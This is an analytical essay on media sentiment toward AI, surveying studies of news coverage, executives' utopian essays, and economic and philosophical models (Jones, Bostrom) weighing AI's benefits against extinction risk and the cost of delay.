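In the longest detailed count, most coverage was hopeful. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots, and paid three online workers to rate each paragraph's attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and to mark any specific hopes and fears. Articles with an average rating above the midpoint counted as optimistic, and these outnumbered pessimistic articles by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. The ratings were fairly reliable, with 70% agreement on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic.

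Within this hopeful coverage, some fears grew quickly. The share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of human control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Worries about jobs also rose sharply. The older hope that AI would make work easier became less common, though hopes for medicine rose. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in fears of losing control in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, using a classifier trained on the newspaper data.

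The tripling started from a low base, with only 231 mentions of lost control in the whole collection. A paragraph counted as expressing a fear if just one of the three workers said so. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on fears about military AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express the fear. They chose the rule because a majority vote would have missed about two fifths of the genuine cases.

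In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested the belief that negative reporting, illustrated with pictures from *The Terminator*, is to blame for public concern about AI. They ran news from 1956 to 2018 through Google's automatic sentiment tool and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that coverage was negative. They called the belief "Terminator Syndrome" because scientists who hold it may not try to talk to the public.

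Their result agrees with the New York Times count but is weaker evidence about how the news portrays AI's future. An automatic sentiment tool measures how positive or negative a passage sounds, and Fast and Horvitz warn that this differs from optimism or pessimism about AI. They also found only no support for a negative slant, which is a weaker result than finding a positive one.

By the last year before ChatGPT, the leading American papers had become more guarded about AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Each article was coded for the benefits and costs it mentioned, exaggerated language, sources, and focus on past, present or future. The tone was generally cautious, and the articles dealt more with everyday uses and current effects than with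 speculative futures. Coverage was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools, which is consistent with the idea that company sources make the news more hopeful.

### Coverage differs by country

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought a surge of articles, and researchers disagree about how it affected their tone. Vicsek and colleagues cite some studies in which risks became more prominent and another in which positive coverage still dominated. Part of the disagreement comes from geography, and part may come from the number of articles, since most researchers have analysed only headlines or parts of articles from this period.

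Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI*, compared newspapers in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India. They turned Cave and Dihal's paired hopes and fears into a coding scheme to count themes that earlier scholars had only described, and used a computer model to identify topics. British and American papers carried more dystopian narratives, mainly about lost jobs and misinformation, while Chinese and Indian papers carried more utopian ones, about technological leadership, economic growth and social progress. This difference between countries doesn't mean that most British or American articles were dystopian.

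Chilean news coverage of AI became more optimistic after ChatGPT's launch, whereas some English-language studies found greater attention to risk. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* uses topic modelling and emotion analysis to examine 1,466 articles from six outlets, ending in 2024. Before ChatGPT, the articles recognised what AI could do but also raised concerns about jobs, governance and human identity. Afterwards, they concentrated on applications, mostly in positive terms, as universities and cultural organisations began to use the technology.

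North American newspapers were less negative about AI than about other subjects, according to the statistical model in *The Many Morals of AI* (2026). A North American article had a 33.1% probability of being negative if it was about AI, and 40.8% if it was about another subject. North American coverage of AI was still more negative than coverage in other regions, where an article about AI had a 12.8% to 14.7% probability of being negative.

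Earlier research also suggests that American journalism is negative in general. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* reports that headlines in popular American outlets became more negative between 2000 and 2019 and expressed more fear and anger. During the coronavirus pandemic, according to *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?*, 91% of stories in major American media were negative, compared with 54% in major outlets elsewhere. The American stories were unusually negative even about vaccine trials. Gopinath's "blitzkrieg of warnings" may therefore partly reflect the general negativity of American news.

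*The Many Morals of AI* also examines the moral of each article, the lesson a reader is meant to draw, and finds North American coverage of AI distinctively cautionary. Negative sentiment explains some of that caution, but a regional difference remains after adjusting for it.

### Counts for 2025 and 2026

According to the available counts, news coverage of AI in 2025 was mostly positive. The media analysis company Carma examined 12,000 articles published that year by 500 outlets in 37 markets. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that 57% of the coverage had a positive frame, and that the media overstated people's excitement in most of the 19 markets where Carma also surveyed the public.

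Carma attributes much of this to whom reporters quote. Chief executives made up almost half of all commentators and generated the most positive coverage, although the public trusted them less than almost any other source. Academics were the most trusted and tended to be more critical. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* found that, among AI leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI received 33% of the attention and Elon Musk 27%. Amodei, who has built his company's reputation on caution, received 4%. Musk has also warned about AI, so the figures do not separate hopeful coverage from fearful coverage, but they do not show the press focusing on the industry's most safety-minded company.

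Narrower samples from the same period also lean positive. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that, of 498 manually coded Danish articles about AI in companies, 47% were positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. The subject probably raised the positive share, because company news tends to come from the companies themselves. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and classes 18.3% as positive, 5.1% as negative and the rest, more than three quarters, as neutral.

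*The guarded engagement loop*, by contrast, cites a large study of global media in which most headlines were again neutral but negative ones outnumbered positive ones. About 24% of headlines in richer countries were negative. Headlines are short, so a classifier has little text to work with, and small differences in its rules or in the choice of outlets can change whether a study counts more positive or negative headlines. The two counts agree mainly that neutral headlines are the most common.

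The first sign of a reversal comes from the third quarter of 2026. Doglu (2026), in *AI Reputation in Media*, reports that Carma reviewed 3,481 articles and found fear in 38% and excitement in 32%, the first time that fear had led. This is a substantial change from Carma's very favourable previous annual count. But that count measured positive framing rather than fear and excitement, so subtracting one result from the other would exaggerate the swing. The quarter also included widely reported AI incidents, and one quarter's data cannot show whether the mood will outlast them.

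The complaint that the news is full of fear poorly described the measured coverage through most of 2025. It fit better in the summer of 2026, though even then fearful coverage led by six percentage points.

### An alarming article need not contain a dystopia

All these percentages measure tone, or something close to it, while the claim that dystopian visions dominate is about how the future is depicted. Many articles have a positive or negative tone without depicting a future at all. An article reporting that a bank has replaced 300 call-centre workers with software is negative, but it doesn't describe a society ruined by AI. A review of a faster chatbot can be positive without suggesting that disease or poverty will end.

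An article's tone can be the opposite of the vision of AI it conveys. The headline "AI finds deadly cancers that doctors miss" expresses a medical hope, but a program that counts negative words could easily class it as bad news. A cheerful business article about a factory with no workers might strike the people who used to work there as the beginning of a dystopia. This is why Fast and Horvitz used human readers, who could judge what a paragraph implied about the future.

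The subjects of the articles suggest that most coverage, positive or negative, falls well short of either extreme. In the Danish sample, 33% of the articles were about company strategy and positioning, the largest category, and more than half were about either that or technology and its development. The positive articles were therefore largely about businesses finding uses for AI. For negative coverage, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares which risks news outlets in different countries report. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category overall, and outlets in the United States, Britain, South Africa and Australia gave them more space than those in India and Israel.

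Medical coverage shows how much an article's subject affects its tone. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI* finds that articles about AI in diagnosis were predominantly positive, far more so than reporting on AI in general, and seldom discussed ethical or legal problems. More medical articles would make AI coverage as a whole look more hopeful, even if reporters' views had not changed.

Wang and colleagues' coding scheme comes closer to measuring visions because it starts from particular hopes and fears. But its categories are broad, with misinformation among the dystopian themes and economic growth among the utopian ones. Growth can speed up without making life far better for nearly everyone, so some of the utopianism in Chinese and Indian newspapers may be ordinary confidence in national development. Similarly, some of the dystopianism in British and American papers is concern about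 existing problems.

A better test would sort articles by the future they describe. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) mentions an earlier study that proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks. This scheme would separate an article about biased hiring software from one about human extinction, although both are negative. It would also separate enthusiasm for a product from the belief that unrestricted progress will transform civilisation. Fast and Horvitz had tried something similar, with categories for a good and a bad "singularity", a point at which technological change transforms human life. Their example of the good outcome was immortality, and their example of the bad one was the replacement of humanity.

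Even that kind of sorting would be difficult for articles that present a vision only in passing. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. All three papers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its arrival as inevitable while leaving open how things would turn out. Magalhães argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists served the interests of large technology companies and gave too little space to people who want to resist it. On his reading, an article can frighten readers and still help the industry by giving them the impression that nobody can stop the technology.

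Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted by Straight Arrow News, describes a cycle in which a new technology first raises wild expectations, the media then divide into utopian and dystopian accounts, and more nuanced reporting follows months later. A sample of news from the weeks after a major release would therefore contain more utopian and dystopian accounts than a sample from a quiet month.

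Counts of articles, like counts of fictional robots, ignore the size of the audience. Unlike the headline experiments, which measured what readers chose, the newspaper studies measured what editors printed. Newspapers could publish a majority of hopeful articles while their readers mostly remember the frightening ones. The published counts of AI coverage cannot show whether this happens, because they do not combine audience figures with coding of articles by their vision of the future.

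## Why people who expect good outcomes still talk mostly about risk

Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from people who expect it to do enormous good. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as one of the moguls most vocal about AI risk, yet he also thinks most people underestimate how good AI could be. People in his position could talk about either subject, and their reasons for emphasizing risk have little to do with what sells films or newspapers.

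### Amodei's reasons for saying little about the benefits

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described the benefits of AI, which he had said little about before. He wrote that people sometimes took him for a pessimist or "doomer", and that they were wrong. He explained that he worked on risks because he thought they were the only obstacle to a "fundamentally positive future".

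His first reason is leverage. He expects market forces to bring AI and many of its benefits whether or not anybody campaigns for them, unless a catastrophe gets in the way. A company that could sell a cancer drug already has a reason to look for one. The risks depend more on what people decide to do, so he thinks talking about them makes more difference. If he is right, how often people mention extinction is a poor guide to how likely they think it is.

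The argument works only where markets deliver, and Amodei allows for exceptions. Later in the same essay he mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but had much less effect than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears. Anyone who expects the same to happen to AI has a good reason to speak up for its benefits, which is roughly what accelerationists such as Andreessen do. They and Amodei disagree about what will happen if nobody campaigns.

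The second reason is that AI companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists, or seem to be distracting people from the drawbacks. In November 2026, for example, an old Anthropic slide about the company's vision for a better world reached the public as a threat. The slide, which came out in litigation, described that vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Axios cited it in a story about people at Anthropic who supposedly wanted humanity to surrender some decisions to AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quoted the Axios report and objected that nobody had voted for such a project. According to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*, Amodei answered that AI must remain under democratic government, that automation could save lives, and that companies may need to slow some uses of it to give workers time to adapt.

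Amodei's other two reasons concern tone. He dislikes how company leaders, and many public figures who warn about AI, talk about the world after advanced AI as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thinks the few people who discuss radical futures do so in a science-fiction style, full of uploaded minds and space travel, which most readers find off-putting and don't take seriously. Karnofsky's survey of utopias suggests Amodei is right to worry about how such visions sound.

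When Amodei did describe the benefits, he tried to avoid these faults by focusing on five areas close to ordinary life: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning. He assumed an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, and asked what it could achieve within five to ten years. He also listed what would slow it down. Cells grow at a fixed speed, data can be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and clinical trials take years. In biology, he wrote, a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, account for much of the progress. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool. He inferred from delays like this that with many more talented researchers, human or artificial, such discoveries could come at least ten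 times faster.

These are one executive's stated motives, and his company may gain from warnings as well as promises, because warning that a product could endanger the world implies that it is powerful. But his later writing is consistent with what he said about leverage, since in both 2024 and 2026 he chose the subject he thought others were neglecting. He wrote about hope in 2024 because he thought both accelerationists and safety advocates had failed to offer it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) returned to risk at length, writing that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, and no longer its risks, were driving many political decisions, and that he wanted to "jolt people awake".

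### Why a small risk can outweigh a large hope

A second argument for warning would hold even if people trusted every AI company. Humanity loses ten years of benefits if it builds a beneficial technology ten years late, but if it goes extinct it loses all of them, and nobody is left to correct the mistake. A person who sees a 90% chance of a wonderful future and a 10% chance of extinction is an optimist by most standards, but may still think the 10% deserves nearly all the attention.

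Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives this argument its most extreme numbers, and it begins with a case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, then every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible, and who gives full weight to people who might never be born, seems obliged to put faster technological progress ahead of almost everything else.

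Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian should care about speed only after doing everything possible about safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices could plausibly delay technology by years or decades. If a settled galaxy would support people for a billion years, one percent of that future is worth ten million years. He therefore estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

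Few people value possible inhabitants of distant galaxies as much as their own neighbours, but an economic model of ordinary incomes shows that the case for caution doesn't depend on counting them.

### How much risk would fast growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in American Economic Review: Insights in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger a society should accept in return for becoming much richer. He imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using it also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep the income it has gained.

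Another year of the AI adds 10% to everyone's consumption from then on, but carries a 1% chance of losing all the life that people would otherwise have had. To compare the two, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of losing a year of life is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so society should go ahead.

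As people get richer, another purchase matters less to them, so they value a year of life more relative to their consumption. The expected loss from the gamble therefore rises with income. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss is then also 10%.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, which economists call log utility, the value of a year of life reaches ten times consumption only when people are about 55 times richer. At 10% growth, that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% annual risk is about 67%, so society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones calls this result surprising in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic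 policy institute (SIEPR).

In one case Jones considers, well-being has a ceiling, and each doubling of consumption closes only half of the remaining gap. An average American today would then already have six sevenths of all the well-being that money could ever provide, and so would have little to gain from taking the risk. The value of a year of life reaches ten times consumption after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer, and the total risk they should accept is about 4%.

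If the annual risk doubles to 2%, the two cases no longer differ. The first year of the AI would cost 12% of consumption and bring in only 10%, so society should never switch it on.

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the moment when society adopts the AI. It shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for different benefits:

| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth, and death rates halve |
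|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Fast (well-being has a ceiling) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If well-being has an upper limit, even infinite income justifies a risk of only a few percent. Two people could therefore agree that AI will bring 10% growth and a 10% chance of extinction, and one would want to go ahead while the other would want to stop because they think extra money does less for people who already have plenty. Jones adds that people on low incomes, for whom extra money still matters a great deal, would be more willing to accept the risk.

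Jones describes the annual risks as "completely made up", so his model can't show whether real AI development is worth the risk. It also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk falls. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause was optimal in certain cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they would accept less risk than the table shows.

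### The cost of waiting

The last column of the table supports the opposite side. If AI also halves death rates, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter even when well-being has a ceiling. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does as people get richer, and Jones can compare the lives that AI saves directly with the lives that it might end. Delay then has victims, because a cure that arrives ten years late can't help people who have already died of the disease.

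In 2003, Bostrom recognized that his case for putting safety first assumed that possible future people count. Some utilitarians hold a "person-affecting" view, on which an act is bad only if it harms somebody who exists or will exist, so failing to create future people harms nobody. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills the people alive now, but they will also die of old age. Bostrom argued that if there is even a small chance that advanced technology could let them live for an enormously long time, utilitarians who hold this view have to weigh the danger of moving too fast against the danger that people die before the technology arrives.

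More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. A healthy person has nothing to gain from playing roulette, whereas a patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. Bostrom argues that refusing to build superintelligence would not make the world safe, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

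His simplest calculation compares life expectancies. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence brought rejuvenation medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40. The result depends heavily on how much the medicine extends life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33%.

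Bostrom's next model adds the most obvious alternative to launching now or never launching, which is to wait while researchers make the system safer. In the model, waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes each year. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it annually, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points. Ordinary deaths almost cancel that gain, and his formula gives a best delay of about eight months. At the same rate of safety progress, the best delay is a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and there should be no delay if it starts at 5%.

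Bostrom finds that some changes to his assumptions favour more caution, such as supposing that people care less about the distant future than about the present, or value their thousandth year of life less than their fiftieth. These changes usually lengthen the best delay, though it becomes very long mainly when the risk starts high and safety improves at a moderate pace. He also thinks researchers will learn most once they have the actual system to study. He summarises his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it at full scale.

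He warns that a pause could backfire, for example by shifting AI work to military programmes or less careful countries, or by discrediting its supporters if no disaster followed. He also argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from speed, since they have less time to wait and less to lose.

### Why few people campaign against delay

The argument from delay is as old as the modern argument for caution, and both owe much to Nick Bostrom, but it has led to far fewer institutes. Part of the explanation is that Bostrom's 2003 paper concluded in favor of safety, and readers remembered that conclusion better than its opening argument about delay. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, writers who use that phrase usually mean the loss that extinction would cause, whereas the paper used it for the loss caused by delay.

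The people who later built organisations around AI risk were often longtermists, who think the welfare of future generations matters enormously, so they had little reason to accept the person-affecting view on which the new argument depends. Even Bostrom doesn't fully accept it. He opened the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by noting that it leaves out the analysis from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, and he told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view "all-things-considered". He defends it as one part of a more complicated morality. He also says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, which makes it hard to organise a campaign around them.

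Other people in the field rejected the paper outright. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström accuses both Bostrom and Amodei of arguing for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. He counts both among the people who have influenced him most, and at 58, he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Other critics objected to the 97% figure because the same calculation would justify a plan that was certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's later models weaken this objection by giving less value to very long lives, but they don't remove the discomfort at trading some people's lives for others' longevity.

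The victims of delay are also hard to organise. Somebody who dies of Alzheimer's disease in 2035 can't know whether faster AI research would have produced a treatment in 2034, and the family will blame the disease. Finally, supporters of speed may not need a movement because, as Amodei argued in 2024, companies already have money to gain from building AI quickly. People who want faster progress can work for these companies or invest in them, while people who want a slower pace have no such business to join and have to campaign. This would leave warnings with more advocates even if the two arguments had convinced equal numbers of people, though nobody has measured how many each has convinced.

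### Whether warnings motivate people

In his essay on AI's benefits, Amodei criticizes his own earlier approach. "Fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough," he wrote, and he thought people needed a good outcome to rally around. Others who worry about AI catastrophe agree, often citing the experience of climate campaigners.

Oxford researchers found that more than 80% of climate news stories framed the subject as a disaster. In *What We Think About When We Try Not to Think About Global Warming*, the psychologist and economist Per Espen Stoknes argued that stories of climate apocalypse had helped to produce a stalemate, because constant fear leads people to feel guilty, deny the problem or stop listening. He recommends adding hopeful stories. Similarly, a 2012 meta-analysis of health messages found that describing the benefits of quitting smoking or exercising changed behaviour more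 than describing the harm of not doing so.

Research on loss aversion seems to favour warnings, since people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. But this result may not carry over to an AI catastrophe. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based their 1979 paper on hypothetical gambles with small stakes and known odds, while nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe and most people can't imagine stakes that large.

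The climate comparison also has weaknesses. It assumes an audience that has heard little except disaster, but counts of AI news coverage don't support that. The health studies measured actions people can take themselves, and someone who reads about superintelligence has no equivalent of giving up cigarettes. Many AI warnings are also meant for officials and researchers, who may react differently from the general public.

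The most important difference is that a hopeful story about solar panels encourages people to buy something that reduces the danger, while one about AI curing cancer encourages them to support the technology that, according to those who warn about AI, creates the danger. Hope might still help if the story made clear that the cures depend on getting safety right, as Amodei tries to do. Otherwise, a reader whose mother has cancer could reasonably conclude that AI development should go faster.

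Amodei thinks frightening messages can also cause a political backlash. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalls that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices got the most attention and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He believes this made a backlash inevitable. His remedy was to keep warning, but to admit uncertainty and ask for limited rules first.

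## Company leaders as the main authors of utopian visions

Novelists have found good futures with AI hard to write, but the people who build and finance the technology regularly describe them. Since 2023, executives and investors have promised medical cures, wealth and freedom from drudgery in manifestos, essays and company blogs. Their visions differ a good deal in content and in how easy they are to picture.

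### The futures they promise

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* has some of the grandest aims and the fewest details. He calls deaths that AI could have prevented, if nobody had held it back, "a form of murder". He thinks technology could provide abundance for 50 billion people on Earth, but he says almost nothing about how they would spend their days. His earlier essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) is easier to picture, because he promises every child an endlessly patient AI tutor.

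Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm invested in OpenAI, estimates in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024) that AI could do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs. He also foresees nearly free medical advice and tutoring. He accepts that many people would lose their income and that governments might have to share out the new wealth, perhaps through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

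In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), an essay of about a thousand words, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence might arrive within "a few thousand days" and that everyone's life could become better than anyone's is now. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expected AI agents to do real cognitive work in 2025, systems to find new insights in 2026 and robots perhaps to do useful physical work in 2027. Readers can check these forecasts, and the one for 2026 looks sound because the blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports a rapid run of mathematical proofs by AI, including one of the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge. Altman admitted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but reassured readers that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. These details make his future less alien, and Karnofsky had complained that utopias seem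 alien.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a short note, *Personal Superintelligence*, in July 2025. He wants everyone to have a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals, and he contrasts this with a future in which a central system does all valuable work and people live on a "dole" of its output. Zuckerberg, whose company sells smart glasses, expects glasses that see what the wearer sees to become people's main computers.

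Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is the most detailed of these visions. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) lists its promises, which include preventing Alzheimer's disease, eliminating most cancers, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan. Amodei also thinks AI-driven growth could raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per person to China's present level within a decade. He has continued to make such promises in his warnings. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay urging companies to slow down, opens with the claim that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

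Company leaders disagree about what people would live on. Andreessen says a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals", whereas Amodei thinks it could be part of the answer. Most of them are also much clearer about what people would receive than about how they would live, as were the Budapest students who imagined robots doing the dishes.

### Two studies of the executives' writing

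*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) tested whether AI's leaders share a belief system. Pérez-Urbina coined "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" for an excessive trust in technology as the best solution to complex social problems. He began with 19 people who have power over how AI is funded, built and used. They were the chief executives and technology chiefs of leading AI companies and of Nvidia, partners at four investment firms, and Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. He found 32 texts of at least 750 words that members of the group had published since 2017. He then ranked the writers by how much and how often they wrote, and kept two texts from each of the top seven.

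Pérez-Urbina labelled each sentence that expressed the doctrine, contradicted it or responded to a worry about AI. A text's score is the weighted number of labels in favour per 1,000 words, minus the weighted number against. For example, if six sentences in a 2,000-word essay present technology as the engine of progress, that is three per 1,000 words. They count double because the idea is central to the doctrine, so they add six points.

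The two most common ideas were that technology will create a better, even utopian world and that it is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Ten of the 14 texts contained both. The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but Andreessen's two texts were extremely one-sided in its favour, while remarks Amodei made in 2023 about Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily the other way. In 13 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a solution. Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged no risks.

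Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Sundar Pichai of Google went from a slightly critical article on regulation in 2020 to a strongly enthusiastic text in 2025. Pérez-Urbina attributes the general shift to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition and rivalry with China, but cautions that two texts by one person may differ because they had different audiences. Pichai wrote the first to explain why Google thought AI needed regulation and the second for a summit about action on AI, so his opinions may have changed less than his scores.

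The scoring also affects the result, because an author who answers a worry about AI with a technical remedy earns double points towards the doctrine. A safety researcher who warned of catastrophe and proposed better ways to control AI could therefore look like a believer in technological supremacy. Pérez-Urbina calls the scores a guide to closer reading, not a measure of anyone's beliefs, and they are best used that way.

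Barkett read only two texts, *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace*, which appeared within weeks of each other, and found the same four moves in both.

- The author first distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei objects to leaders who talk like prophets, then foresees an "eternal 1991", a lasting victory for liberal democracy.
- He makes AI seem inevitable. Altman runs from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age and sums up decades of disputed research and investment as "deep learning worked".
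- He admits a problem and quickly dissolves it. Altman compares people who fear for their jobs to lamplighters, whose trade nobody now misses.
- He makes his company seem necessary without discussing its business. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or what investors expect.

Barkett argues that two rivals with such different personalities and attitudes to risk would not write so similarly unless their companies' position pushed them to. He accepts that imitation and market pressure may also have contributed. A larger problem is that he chose two hopeful essays by the heads of AI companies and compared them with nothing else. A university scientist or a charity arguing for a cure might also admit a difficulty and then explain how to overcome it. Without a comparison with writing of that kind, it is hard to tell which of the four moves come from running an AI company and which from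 trying to persuade people.

The two studies even disagree about Amodei's essay. Pérez-Urbina puts it in a milder category, "benign techno-optimism", partly because writers in this category dispute that technology brings progress by itself. Barkett finds inevitability at the essay's centre. He cites a passage in which Amodei says that AI can take humanity more quickly to where it "was already headed", a claim Amodei had qualified with the words "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". The two disagree about how much this qualification limits the claim, so their conclusions depend partly on judgement.

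These small samples show that some important people hold a utopian vision of AI, but they are too small to show what most executives think. Pérez-Urbina's sample excludes Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind because neither had published an eligible text. Neither study can show that company leaders write more utopias than other people do, since neither sampled academics, novelists or campaigners. The evidence for that claim is the prominence of the leaders' essays, which is weaker evidence than a count would be. Neither study examined whether readers believe the essays.

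### Why the industry needs large promises

AI companies have to pay for chips, electricity and researchers to train a model before they learn what customers will pay for it. Investors have to commit money before there are profits to judge, so they rely on estimates of how large the business could become.

Suppose a company needs $20 billion for its next model. An investor who thinks the company will be worth $15 billion will refuse. Another investor, who sees a 5% chance that it will be worth $2 trillion, values that chance at $100 billion and will invest, even though he expects the company to fail. An unlikely promise can therefore raise money if it is large enough and investors think it possible. This favours visions of a transformed world over modest improvements.

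Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was advertising a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. That is the revenue a company could earn if it won every possible customer, and $30 trillion is about a quarter of the world's annual output. Ordinary software could hardly produce so much revenue, so the estimate makes sense only if AI does a large share of the world's paid work. Khosla presents that change as a possible utopia, and it can attract investors, but many workers fear it.

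Promises also attract staff and political goodwill, and the sociology of expectations suggests that this support helps to make the promises come true. Barkett thinks the executives' essays are messages to investors and regulators, but that they also help to establish company leaders as the people entitled to decide what the technology is for.

Promises can also go unfulfilled for a long time. Rehak quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complaining in 1972 that he read every day that computers would soon take over people's jobs. People kept making this promise even though the 1960s and 1970s produced no usable breakthroughs.

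### Are the warnings advertising too?

If hopeful essays help a company raise money, frightening ones might too. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims but presents them as harmful rather than beneficial. A firm might boast that its software can steer what people buy, and a critic might warn that the software controls minds. Both tell the public that the software works extremely well. Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists, but the idea applies even more directly to executives who warn about their own products.

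Andreessen made a different accusation in *Why AI Will Save the World*, using the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". American Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was harmful, while bootleggers profited by selling it illegally. Andreessen thinks some people who call for AI regulation are sincere, like the Baptists, while others are like the bootleggers, especially executives who would profit if rules protected them from new competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* traces the argument to George Stigler, who held that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

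The two accusations imply different behaviour. If the warnings are advertising, companies can be expected to warn loudly and avoid anything that costs them money. If they are a bid for protection from competition, companies can be expected to ask for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves.

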